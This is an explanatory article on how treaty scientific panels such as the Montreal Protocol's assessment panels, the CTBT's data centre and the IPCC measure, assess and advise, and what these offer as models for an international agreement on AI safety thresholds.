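# Scientific advisory panels in treaties as models for judging AI safety

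## What a treaty's scientific panel does, and why an AI agreement might need one

Some international treaties depend on facts that most member governments cannot establish alone, such as how fast the ozone layer is thinning, or whether a tremor under a mountain came from an earthquake or a bomb. Governments often get these facts from an advisory panel, a body of experts that reports findings to them but does not make their decisions. Assessment panels do this for the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy ozone. A monitoring network with a data centre in Vienna serves the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports on the science behind the UN's climate treaty. Since 2023, researchers have proposed similar bodies for artificial intelligence, some as part of an agreement that would limit AI development.

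After signing such an agreement, each party (a state that the treaty binds) would have to keep checking whether the treaty's binding limits, called control measures, were still appropriate. In the Montreal Protocol, a control measure is typically a cap on producing a chemical. In most AI proposals, it is a limit on the size of a training run, usually measured in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

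Nobody agrees on the threshold at which a treaty's rules should start to apply to AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals and lists suggested thresholds of 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The highest is ten thousand times the lowest. Any of these thresholds would also become outdated, because better algorithms let developers build the same model with less compute. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who proposed the lowest figure, want the parties to meet at least once a year to review it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think a review every couple of months may be necessary.

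Compute is only a stand-in for danger, so many proposals add capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, including dangerous tasks. The results of these tests also need interpreting. Scholefield and colleagues report that changing the wording of a test question can shift a model's score considerably. They also cite researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because it may answer biology questions well without being able to help a novice build a weapon. At least one draft agreement targets superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, for which no test results exist yet.

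### Who can judge the evidence

Most governments could not do this reading themselves. The task is easier under the test ban, where the science is old, the data are free and the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, provides the software and trains people to use it. Yet twenty-five years after the treaty opened for signature, about a quarter of the signatory states still lacked a secure account for receiving the data, a national centre for working with them, or both (CTBTO, 2023). In 2022 the CTBTO started a programme to close the gap, and the programme was still a central part of its training work in 2025 (CTBTO, 2026).

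AI starts from a worse position because the companies that a treaty would restrict hold much of the evidence. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article from late 2024 on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 51 notable models from industry in 2023 and 15 from universities. Over 70% of people with new AI doctorates were going into industry by 2022, and fewer than 20% stayed in academia, down from 42% in 2011. A government without its own experts would have to rely on what developers tell it. That invites capture, in which people steer a body's findings to protect their own interests.

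A few governments, including those of the United States and China, have their own experts and host nearly all the leading AI developers. Even if only these governments mattered, they would probably still need a panel, because neither the United States nor China would take the other's word about what its laboratories are doing. The test ban's negotiators faced the same problem with the nuclear powers. They let every state use its own intelligence and also gave all parties equal access to one common set of data.

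### Four jobs that people run together

A call for "an IPCC for AI" can mean several things. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP.

Measuring means finding out how much compute a run used, or how a model scored on an evaluation. Assessing means weighing the existing evidence on a question, such as whether models just under the cap can help a novice make a pathogen, and stating how sure the experts are. Treaty bodies call the resulting report an assessment. Advising on options means describing what would probably follow if the parties lowered the cap to 10²³, left it alone or replaced it with a test of capabilities, without recommending one. Deciding means making the choice, and it includes the compliance judgment of whether a state has broken its obligations.

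Measurement, assessment and decision-making call for different people and go wrong in different ways. Technicians can redo a bad measurement, and rival experts can find the flaws in a bad assessment if its writers have shown their evidence. Decision-making involves trade-offs, such as how much economic growth to give up for how much safety, on which a virologist or a machine-learning researcher has no special authority.

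In 1955, the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific committee on the effects of atomic radiation. The committee, which now has 31 member states, evaluates sources of radiation and their effects but leaves standards to the International Atomic Energy Agency and other bodies, which use its findings. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, credit this separation with preserving the committee's authority for nearly seventy years, and argue that keeping assessment apart from regulation consistently makes a panel more credible. Their evidence is a set of institutional histories that includes no comparable body that did both jobs and lost its standing, so "consistently" is a strong claim for this evidence.

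Separating scientific assessment from regulation does not guarantee that governments will accept the findings. Between 2005 and 2008, more than 400 experts with no regulatory power assessed the world's agricultural science, but the United States, Canada and Australia rejected their final report. Velasco and colleagues attribute the rejection to economic interests and entrenched policy positions.

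Some AI proposals deliberately recombine the jobs of measuring, assessing and deciding. Scholefield and colleagues themselves recommend a network of government AI safety institutes that would oversee audits of models and could halt development if they found the risk unacceptable. The same institutes would then assess the risk and decide whether to act, and in many cases would do the measuring as well. This would be fast, which matters a lot if a model is dangerous and its developer wants to continue. But it would also give anyone who dislikes a halt a reason to attack the audits.

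### Where the three treaty bodies stand

The test ban treaty's International Data Centre comes closest to pure measurement. Its staff turn signals from monitoring stations into lists of located events. Article II of the treaty makes the centre part of the organisation's Technical Secretariat (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). The treaty's protocol leaves "final judgements" about the nature of an event to the states (CTBTO, 2023).

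The negotiators evidently did not regard this as full scientific advice, because the same Article II lets the parties add a separate Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts. The treaty is not in force. By August 2025, 178 states had ratified it, but these included only 35 of the 44 whose ratification it needs, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). The data centre therefore runs provisionally, under a commission that the signatories set up in 1996 to prepare for the treaty's start.

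The ozone panels assess evidence and advise on options. Article 6 of the protocol, as given in the NUS Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019), requires the parties to review the control measures at least every four years, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each review, the parties must convene expert panels, choosing their members and what they will examine. The panels report within a year, and the meeting of the parties decides on any change. A separate procedure deals with parties that break the rules.

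The IPCC assesses evidence and describes options without recommending one. Unlike the other two bodies, it is separate from the treaty it informs. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988, four years before governments adopted the climate convention, and it has its own membership, now 195 governments.

Drafters of an AI agreement can choose between a panel created by the treaty and one outside it. Parties that create their own panel can ask it the questions they have to answer and receive its report before they vote. They can also fill it with sympathetic members or avoid asking it awkward questions. A panel outside the treaty is harder for the parties to steer in this way, and it can start work before any treaty exists, as the IPCC did. However, the treaty does not oblige an outside panel to report when a decision is due.

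### The proposals of 2023

Researchers drew on these bodies in early proposals for international AI institutions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, in which experts would establish a common scientific position on the technology's risks and opportunities. Its models were the IPCC, the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity, and the Montreal Protocol's Scientific Assessment Panel. The paper separated assessing from deciding by proposing a different institution, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the UN's civil aviation body, to set safety standards and possibly monitor compliance. Two further institutions would spread access to AI and carry out safety research.

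They argue for the commission mainly because some dangers of advanced AI may call for international action before any harm has occurred, and governments are unlikely to act together while experts lack even a shared understanding of where the technology is heading.

Ho and colleagues warned that a panel meant to assess existing research would have little to work with, because in 2023 there was little research on the risks of advanced AI. For comparison, they cite a recent IPCC assessment, which 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote on the basis of 14,000 papers. The commission might first have to stimulate the missing research by holding conferences and publishing research agendas. They also wanted a clear buffer between the experts and the policymakers, but doubted that it would hold if states nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, because AI has no discipline as robust as climate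 science to help withstand political pressure. Broad representation gives a panel legitimacy, but on a subject this contested it could also keep the members from agreeing on anything meaningful. Ho and colleagues concluded that the aim was worthwhile in most circumstances, but that a commission might fail at it and that smaller, less formal panels might suit the pace of AI better.

Five of the paper's eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, one of them as a contractor. Their affiliations don't discredit the argument, which casts doubt on an easy fix, but they do illustrate how hard it is to assemble expertise on frontier AI without including the developers.

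Robert Trager, another of the eleven, led a separate proposal in the same year for an International AI Organisation. As Scholefield and colleagues summarise it, this body would certify states that comply with international standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Its suggested models were the organisations that coordinate internet addresses and technical standards. Because its compliance judgments would have commercial consequences, such a body would use a scientific panel's findings but would be a poor substitute for the panel.

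### Believed, relevant and on time

At the UN's 2025 ocean conference, governments promised to support scientific bodies that supply "timely, credible and salient" information (quoted in Velasco and colleagues). These three criteria work well for judging any treaty panel, if "salient" is taken to mean relevant to the decision at hand.

Credibility is the hardest to earn, because a panel most needs to convince the readers who dislike its findings. Its funding also affects its credibility. The radiation committee draws on the UN's regular budget, which keeps the committee stable and small. The IPCC depends partly on voluntary contributions, and Velasco and colleagues warn that donors may influence its priorities or timetable.

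A credible panel may still not provide the information governments need to choose a rule. The radiation committee's mandate excludes economic effects and policy options, so a government that wants to know what a stricter rule would cost must look elsewhere. Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol avoids this gap by requiring technical and economic information alongside the science. An AI panel that reported only on how dangerous models are would give the parties little help in deciding whether to lower a threshold, because they would also need to know what the lower threshold would prevent and what it would cost.

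Existing bodies differ enormously in how quickly they report. According to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, states receive a first automatic list of events one hour after a suspicious signal and, within two days, a bulletin checked by analysts, although radioactive traces may take weeks to drift to a station. The ozone panels report at least every four years, and traditional assessments such as the IPCC's take five to seven years. Even the ozone cycle would be too slow if parties to an AI agreement had to revisit a compute threshold every year. The UN's new scientific panel on AI is accordingly due to report annually.

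Founding a panel also takes time, which *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* calls the biggest challenge of all. The IPCC took nearly a decade to launch and two more years to publish a report. Some people in the industry, by contrast, were predicting human-level AI within three years, which counting from late 2024 means around the end of 2027. A panel started in late 2024 and moving at the IPCC's pace would publish its first report in the mid-2030s.

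Making a panel's findings more credible can also make the panel slower. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which takes time and opens the text to political negotiation, but also makes the findings hard for those governments to disown later. The same article describes a proposed solution from a report by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford AI Governance Initiative. The UN would run a slower process to build support among all governments on broad policy questions, while a separate body of scientists would report more often on extreme risks and contribute its work to the UN process.

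## How ozone assessments change what the Montreal Protocol controls

In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments at first agreed only to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and cleaning fluids. By November 1992, they had agreed that developed countries would stop using CFCs almost entirely within little more than three years. Expert panels supplied the reasons for the change, and the treaty already contained a procedure that let the parties act on them without ratifying a new text.

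As signed in 1987, the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* capped each party's yearly consumption of CFCs (production plus imports minus exports) at half its 1986 level, starting in the middle of 1998. It capped production at the same level, with some extra allowance for supplying developing countries. The cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise, so a government that doubted the science would have needed a large coalition to stop it.

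### Adding up different chemicals

A cap on a family of chemicals needs a way to add them together, because a tonne of one may destroy far more ozone than a tonne of another. The protocol uses the ozone depletion potential (ODP), an estimate of how much ozone a given mass of a chemical destroys compared with the same mass of CFC-11, whose ODP is 1. The consolidated treaty text from the NUS Centre for International Law lists ODPs of 0.8 for CFC-113, once a popular solvent; 0.055 for HCFC-22, a refrigerant that replaced some CFCs; and 10 for halon-1301, a gas for fighting fires.

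Each party multiplies its tonnes of a chemical by the ODP and adds up the results within each group of chemicals. Suppose a country consumed 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 500 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986:

(1,000 × 1.0) + (500 × 0.8) = 1,400 ODP-weighted tonnes

Under the 1987 rule the country had to get down to 700. It could give up all its CFC-113, which removes 400, and another 300 tonnes of CFC-11, or it could keep its CFC-113 and cut CFC-11 by 700 tonnes. Either option satisfies the treaty, so each country can start with the uses that are cheapest to replace.

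Chemists estimate these weights, but the parties agree on the values and write them into the treaty's annexes, where they stay until the parties vote to change them. For many of the HCFCs, chemists could offer only a range, and the parties agreed to use the highest value in it. Because the annexes fix the values, a government cannot lower its total by citing a study with a lower estimate.

Nobody has agreed on a comparable weight for AI. Under a simple cap on training compute, an operation used to train a weather model counts the same as one used to train a model that might help someone design a pathogen.

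### What the first panels found

The first review under Article 6 was due in 1990. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which hosts the treaty's secretariat, set up four panels for it in October 1988, before the protocol had entered into force. The panels covered atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics. They had finished by July 1989, when UNEP's *Note by the Executive Director* (1989) laid out the results for governments.

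Their main finding was that the treaty was too weak. Even if every country complied, halving CFCs would probably not prevent further ozone loss, and the hole over Antarctica might never close. About half of the ozone there was disappearing each southern spring, and CFCs were a major cause. After correcting older measurements for instrument errors, scientists also found that winter ozone over northern latitudes had fallen by 2–6% between 1969 and 1986, which natural processes could not explain. Forecasts had moved up and down for more than a decade, but governments now had evidence of losses that had already happened. According to the note, each 1% loss of ozone might produce 3% more cases of non-melanoma skin cancer.

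Governments also needed to know whether they could manage without CFCs. The technology panel concluded that they could cut the controlled CFCs by 95–98% by 2000 and eliminate them by about 2005. Giving up halons completely was also feasible but harder, because fires would damage more buildings and equipment. The economics panel found that cost need not rule out any of the options, provided that someone paid for substitutes in countries that could not afford them.

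UNEP then set out five illustrative options, ranging from leaving the protocol unchanged to phasing out CFCs, halons, methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride while also restricting the chemicals that would replace them. Only the strictest option could potentially return the atmosphere to its condition before CFCs, and even then fully repairing the ozone hole could take centuries. UNEP also estimated that each year's delay would add perhaps a decade to the ozone layer's recovery. However, moving fast meant scrapping factories early and perhaps adopting worse substitutes in a hurry.

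The options came with a recommendation from Mostafa Tolba, then UNEP's executive director, which was his own. He urged governments to cut all the controlled chemicals by 95% by 2000, end their use by 2005, and add methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride to the list.

### From a finding to a binding limit

Before the parties vote, the panels' findings go to the open-ended working group, a preparatory meeting that every party can attend. In late August 1989, the group met in Nairobi to combine the four reports into one synthesis and to draft changes to the treaty. The panels' chairs had drafted the synthesis, but governments finished it, so negotiators helped write the summary of the evidence. UNEP planned to publish the full reports separately that November, which would let anyone check the summary against them.

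The working group had little time. Article 2(9) requires the secretariat to send proposals to the parties at least six months before the meeting that votes on them, so proposals for the June 1990 vote in London had to go out by the end of December 1989.

On 29 June 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, five years before the date Tolba had recommended and the technology panel had thought feasible for complete elimination. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), a US agency's copy of the decision, gives 7 March 1991 as the day the new binding limits took effect, 29 months after the first panels.

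The decision cites the Article 6 assessments as its basis. That is weak evidence of the panels' influence, because the treaty requires adjustments to have that basis. The timing is better evidence, since governments abandoned halving within a year of learning that it would fail. But they also went further than the technology panel thought industry could go, so the panels can't have been the only influence on them.

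An adjustment changes an existing control measure and binds every party, including those that voted against it, without national ratification. Under Article 2(9), the parties must first seek consensus. If that fails, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The new limit normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies the parties. A party that opposes the new limit can avoid it only by leaving the treaty, which requires four years under the original limits and a year's notice.

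The 1987 voting rule also required two-thirds of the parties to agree, but those parties had to represent at least half of the total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which gave the biggest users a good chance of blocking a change. The 1990 London Amendment, whose text is published by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, replaced this condition with the two separate majorities. Developing countries voting as a bloc can now stop an adjustment even if they use little of the chemical. Drafters of an AI agreement would also have to decide whether to weight votes. Weighting them by computing power would give most of the control to the United States and China, but those countries might stay out if votes were unweighted.

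The panels produced another round of assessments in 1991, less than four years after the last. In November 1992, in Copenhagen, the parties moved the phase-out of CFCs forward from 2000 to 1996 and required a 75% cut by 1994. Developing countries with low consumption could delay compliance by ten years, and the parties could still permit uses they agreed were essential.

### What a vote cannot change

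An adjustment can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already lists and revise their ozone-depletion weights. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In 1990, the parties adjusted the CFC schedule and, at the same meeting, adopted the London Amendment, which added carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and ten more CFCs. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) shows how differently the two kinds of decision proceeded.

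| Decision | Adopted | In force | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| London adjustments | June 1990 | March 1991 | All parties |
| London Amendment | June 1990 | August 1992 | Parties that ratify it |
| Copenhagen adjustments | November 1992 | September 1993 | All parties |
| Kigali Amendment | October 2016 | January 2019 | Parties that ratify it |

Three years after the London Amendment was adopted, 65 parties had ratified it. The Ozone Secretariat's handbook also records that the 1987 text had let parties add new chemicals by a two-thirds vote, and that the London Amendment deleted that sentence. Governments were evidently much more willing to be outvoted on how fast to cut chemicals they had already agreed to cut than on which chemicals the treaty covered.

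The Kigali Amendment, the latest, covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which industry adopted to replace the older chemicals. HFCs do almost no harm to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so the parties weight them by their warming effect instead of their ODP. Carbon News, writing before the 2026 assessment, counted 164 ratifications, so more than thirty of the protocol's 198 parties had not joined. They have a reason to, because parties to the amendment must ban trade in HFCs with states that have not accepted the limits. Ratification is slow, but the amendment seems to be working. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

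Under this division, a lot would depend on what an AI agreement's first text covers. If it caps training runs, the parties could lower the cap by a vote. But if developers then found a way to get dangerous capabilities by running existing models for longer, with little extra training, the parties might need an amendment, which each government could take its time to ratify. Drafters could avoid some of this delay by listing several quantities at the start, even if they set no limits on some of them.

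Even the fast route is slow compared with AI development. The two notice periods, one before the vote and one after it, took up about a year of the 29 months between the first ozone panels and the London limits. Drafters could shorten the notice periods, but it would be harder to shorten the months in which governments read the evidence and bargain over it.

### The engineers on the technology panel

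After the 1990 meeting, the parties merged the technology and economics panels into the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (Ozone Secretariat, *Assessment Panels*, 2004). There have been three panels ever since. Hundreds of atmospheric scientists contribute to the scientific panel's work. The environmental-effects panel consists mainly of specialists in how ultraviolet light affects living things and chemicals. The technology panel has to find out whether an airline, a hospital or a refrigerator maker can do without a particular substance, and how soon.

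The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* call for 18 to 22 members, with about half from developing countries. Governments nominate them, and the meeting of the parties appoints them for up to four years at a time. They serve as individuals and may not take instructions from a government, a company or a campaign group. Current representatives of a party cannot be members.

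Technical options committees, each with about twenty members, do most of the detailed work. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer* lists five: foams, fire suppression, refrigeration and air conditioning, medical and chemical uses, and the pesticide methyl bromide. The panel can attach comments to a committee's report, but it passes the report to the parties unaltered except for corrections the committee's chairs have accepted. The panel and its committees meet without observers, but anyone can send them information.

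The panels write their reports by consensus and must include minority views. This combination is sensible because, under consensus alone, one member could delay a report or weaken it until it was useless. Recording the dissent allows the other members to proceed, and governments learn that an expert disagreed and why.

The panel gives technical and economic information and, when asked, technical recommendations. Under its terms, it may not recommend policy or judge how well a country's national plan is working. It issues a progress report each May or June, the working group discusses the report about a month later, and the parties meet towards the end of the year. The parties therefore hear from their experts more often than the treaty's minimum of once every four years.

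Many of the panel's members have been engineers from companies that used the chemicals. The panel has rules on disclosure and recusal to limit the risk of industry capture. Companies that use a chemical also have less reason to defend it than companies that make it. A producer of CFC-113 loses its market when the chemical is phased out, whereas a company that cleans circuit boards with it mostly needs something that cleans them. Its engineers know whether a substitute works because they have to run a production line with it. When they report that the substitute is good enough, a rival firm or a sceptical trade ministry has trouble dismissing the report as environmentalists' wishful thinking.

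The arrangement could also make the panel too cautious, since user companies would rather have more time. The early record is consistent with this worry. In 1989 the technology panel expected complete elimination to be feasible by about 2005, and three years later the parties settled on 1996. However, the treaty also changed how soon elimination was feasible. Once companies knew that CFCs were going to disappear, they had a strong reason to invest in substitutes, which then arrived sooner. The panel could hardly have allowed for that in a forecast made before the 1990 decision.

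Industry experts remain involved. Helen Walter-Terrinoni, who works for an American trade association for air-conditioning and refrigeration companies, is a co-author of the 2026 scientific assessment's chapter with information for policymakers, according to the author list published by NOAA, the US oceanic and atmospheric agency. She also belongs to the technology panel.

It isn't obvious who would fill this role for AI. The closest match to a user-industry engineer might be someone at a bank or hospital who can tell whether a smaller or more restricted model does the job. Such people could say a good deal about what a limit would cost, but they would know much less about whether the most advanced models are dangerous. Most of the people who do know work for the developers, the equivalent of the CFC producers.

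### How air samples exposed hidden production

Each party reports its own production, imports and exports, so a country can report zero production even if it is hiding a factory or has failed to notice one. Atmospheric measurements provide a check on these reports. In 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in the journal Nature that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

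Old foams and refrigerators leak CFC-11 for decades, so some would have reached the air even without new production. But those leaks should shrink as the old equipment disappears, and chemists know roughly how quickly sunlight breaks the gas down in the upper atmosphere, so they can estimate how fast its concentration should fall. The measured concentration was falling more slowly than that, and new production was the most plausible explanation.

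Scientists need stations downwind of a gas's source to locate it, because a global average cannot show where the gas comes from. At those stations, concentrations jump when air arrives from the direction of the source. Axios' *UN report* (2023), on the scientific panel's newly completed assessment, traces the rogue emissions mainly to factories in northeastern China. Those emissions had fallen significantly since 2018, which put the ozone layer back on course to recover within four decades.

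If the parties had relied on declarations alone, they would have still believed that production had stopped. The measurements showed that somebody in a region was releasing a banned chemical, but not whether a government was at fault, so they did not amount to a judgment on compliance.

The parties now face a similar puzzle with HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22. It is one of the most potent greenhouse gases the treaty controls, and a tonne of it warms the climate as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century. At the parties' meeting in Kigali in November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the scientific and technology panels said that countries were still reporting lower emissions than air measurements indicate. The parties' response was mild for such a potent gas. They encouraged governments to share measurement-based data voluntarily and asked the scientific panel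 for more analysis.

The parties did even less about the monitoring network. Several regions, especially in the Global South, have few stations. The parties discussed who would pay for new ones, who would own the data and who would be liable if something went wrong, but they could not agree and adopted no decision. Two months earlier, Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) had reported a World Meteorological Organization warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing. The CFC-11 case is a good argument for independent measurement, but it depended on stations that needed funding even in years when their data showed nothing unusual.

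AI offers no shared atmosphere to sample. A training run produces heat and uses electricity, but neither reveals what the model can do.

### The assessment of 2026

The latest scientific assessment has taken more than two years to prepare. Its organisers circulated a discussion paper to scientists in 2024, according to NOAA's timetable. Authors had to deliver second drafts by the end of January 2026, outside experts reviewed them in April, and every paper the assessment cites had to be accepted for publication by 1 June. The scientists met in Geneva for five days in July to settle the executive summary. Governments had that summary before their November meeting, and the full report is due at the end of December.

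NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) covers a subject the protocol does not regulate, the effects on ozone of spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. Panels can thus warn the parties of a problem early. The assessment lists four panel chairs, one from Britain, one from Rwanda and two from US government agencies. The chairs can bring new scientific issues to the yearly meetings without waiting for the next full report.

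Feedstock emissions have exposed a weak assumption in the treaty. Chemical companies use some ozone-depleting substances as feedstock, the raw material for making other products. The protocol excludes this use from its definition of production because nearly all of the substance was expected to be used up. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, trace the exclusion to an assumption that only 0.5% of the amount produced would escape. The scientific panel's 2022 assessment found larger emissions than expected, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). That assessment expected the Antarctic ozone layer to recover by around 2066. Research reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) suggests that feedstock emissions, together with debris from spacecraft,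 could delay recovery by up to a decade and push it towards the 2070s.

Closing the feedstock exclusion would probably require an amendment, because the exclusion is in the treaty's definitions and a vote under Article 2(9) can only adjust limits and weights. An AI treaty could easily have a similar gap. Its drafters might, for example, exempt academic research or the fine-tuning of existing models because both seemed harmless when the treaty was signed.

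The technology panel's most closely watched work in 2026 was its estimate of how much money the protocol's Multilateral Fund would need for 2027–2029. Richer countries use the fund to help developing ones comply, and the parties had to decide how much to put in it. The panel gave its first estimate to the working group in July, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that by November the panel's range was $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion.

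The parties agreed on $695 million, nearly half of it unspent money carried over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat calls the package adequate, though it is little more than half of the panel's lowest figure. To save money, the parties at the same meeting also cut back some of the panel's in-person meetings and told two of its committees to report every two years unless the parties need something sooner.

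## How ozone experts judge requests for exemptions

The technology panel mostly describes whole industries, but it also judges requests from individual countries. After the treaty bans a chemical, a government can ask to keep producing or importing some of it for a particular purpose. The panel recommends how much to allow, and the parties decide.

### What a government has to show

One of the parties' two tests, Decision IV/25 from 1992, covers "essential uses" of CFCs and most other banned chemicals. A use is essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and if no technically and economically feasible alternative is available that is acceptable for health and the environment. Even then, the parties allow new production only if users have taken all economically feasible steps to limit use and emissions, and existing stocks cannot meet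 the need. The best-known essential use was the CFC propellant in asthma inhalers. In a later decision on inhalers, the parties reaffirmed that this use would not qualify if acceptable alternatives were available.

The test for methyl bromide is looser. Farmers inject this gas into soil before planting to kill worms, fungi and weeds, and millers fumigate buildings with it. Developed countries had to stop using it by January 2005 and developing countries by 2015, except for "critical uses". Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*, agreed in 1997, a government must determine that going without the gas would cause "a significant market disruption", but it does not have to show that the use serves health, safety or society. It must also show that users have no feasible alternative suited to the crop and the circumstances, that they have minimised their use and emissions, that stocks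 are insufficient, and that there is a proper effort to develop alternatives and get them approved. The panel reviews all of this except the market disruption, which the government judges itself.

### From nomination to decision

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference* sets out the current timetable, which the parties adopted in 2004. A government nominates a quantity of methyl bromide for a particular use by 24 January. The methyl bromide committee, which works under the technology panel, sends back questions in early March and meets in April. The secretariat publishes the committee's recommendations in mid-May. The government can argue its case in July and send more evidence in August. The committee then reconsiders the disputed requests and issues final recommendations in October, shortly before the parties' annual meeting.

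The committee can recommend the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing, or say that it is unable to assess the request. The government formally bears the burden of proof. But when the committee proposes a cut, it must cite its evidence and show where alternatives work in similar circumstances, so in practice it bears part of the burden too.

Much of the testing is arithmetic based on the committee's standard assumptions, which are listed in the UNEP Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluations of 2006 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Matters* (2006). Suppose a government asks for 25 tonnes of methyl bromide to treat 100 hectares of tomatoes, or 250 kg per hectare. If the main pest is nutsedge, a stubborn weed, the committee assumes that 175 kg per hectare is enough when growers mix the gas with another fumigant and cover the soil with an airtight film,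 which reduces the total to 17.5 tonnes. If the committee also thinks growers can move a quarter of the crop to alternatives in time, it recommends about 13 tonnes. It makes exceptions for local rules, such as a Californian safety regulation that kept growers from using the most airtight films.

Some requests need more investigation. Australia had permission to use 5.13 tonnes of the gas on rice in 2007 and asked for another 4.075 because it expected a large harvest. The committee calculated that this would mean using 50% more gas than in 2006 for a crop about 20% larger, so it recommended 2.25 tonnes, enough for a 20% increase. It also noticed that official statistics put Australia's rice consumption far below the figure in the request, and it suspected that insects were getting into the packets through holes the applicant had punched in them. Australia also requested a further 9.2 tonnes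 for 2008, but the committee said it could not assess that request. The parties still allowed up to 9.2 tonnes, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Critical use exemptions* (2006).

### The deadlock over American farms

In their first round of requests for 2005, the first year of the ban, governments nominated 17,002 tonnes, of which the United States accounted for 9,921, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Summary of issues on the agenda* (2004). In October 2003, the panel put about 10,500 tonnes of the total into a new category called "noted", which meant that alternatives existed but the government had given reasons why its farmers could not use them. The parties therefore had no recommendation to accept or reject for most of the tonnage.

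The parties met in Nairobi that November and could not agree. The United States said its farmers had no affordable alternatives and wanted exemptions lasting several years. The European Community wanted yearly reviews, shrinking amounts and a committee that governments and special interests could not pressure. The parties told the committee to sort the "noted" requests into its ordinary categories, and they called the first extraordinary meeting in the protocol's history.

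When the committee reconsidered those requests in February 2004, it recommended almost 80% of the tonnage. Overall, it recommended 8,942 tonnes for the United States, 90% of what the country had requested. The panel said it had given governments the benefit of the doubt and would be stricter in future. The experts had mostly deferred to the applicants, so politicians had little need to overrule them at this stage.

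The extraordinary meeting took place in Montreal in March 2004. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *1st Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol (ExMOP-1)* (2004), there were rumours that the dispute could drive the United States out of the treaty, although the American government reaffirmed its commitment. The parties approved 13,256 tonnes for eleven countries, for 2005 only. They capped how much of the gas each country could use and limited new production and imports to 30% of the 1991 level, so a country that wanted to use more than that had to draw on its stocks. The United States could use 8,942 tonnes but produce or import only 7,659, so about 1,300 tonnes had to come from stocks. Spain, whose bloc had argued for strictness, got 1,059 tonnes, although the committee had recommended 781.

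The parties also set up a group of 24 governments, half of them from developing countries, to review how the committee worked. The resulting rules require the committee to explain its reasoning, include people with practical experience of the alternatives, and submit its standard assumptions to the parties for approval every year. This approval makes the assumptions harder to attack later, but it gives governments that request exemptions a say in the standards the committee applies to their requests.

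### The decision of 2006

For 2008, the United States asked for 6,415 tonnes and the committee recommended 4,339. The sharpest disagreement was over how fast growers could switch. Most of the committee concluded from the experience of Spain, Italy and Australia that American growers of tomatoes, peppers, aubergines and south-eastern strawberries could move 25% of their use to alternatives in 2008. Four of the 31 members present dissented. They thought the committee should accept a government's own timetable unless it had strong evidence from the same circumstances. They argued that growers elsewhere had switched quickly partly because their governments had restricted the supply of the gas.

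The four dissenters were right about the restrictions, which the majority also acknowledged. But if a government's timetable decides the matter, a government that chooses not to restrict supply can cite its growers' slow progress as a reason for another exemption. The dissenters all came from one country and asked the panel not to print their names. The panel's chairs agreed "with reservation" and asked the parties whether to allow anonymous dissent in future.

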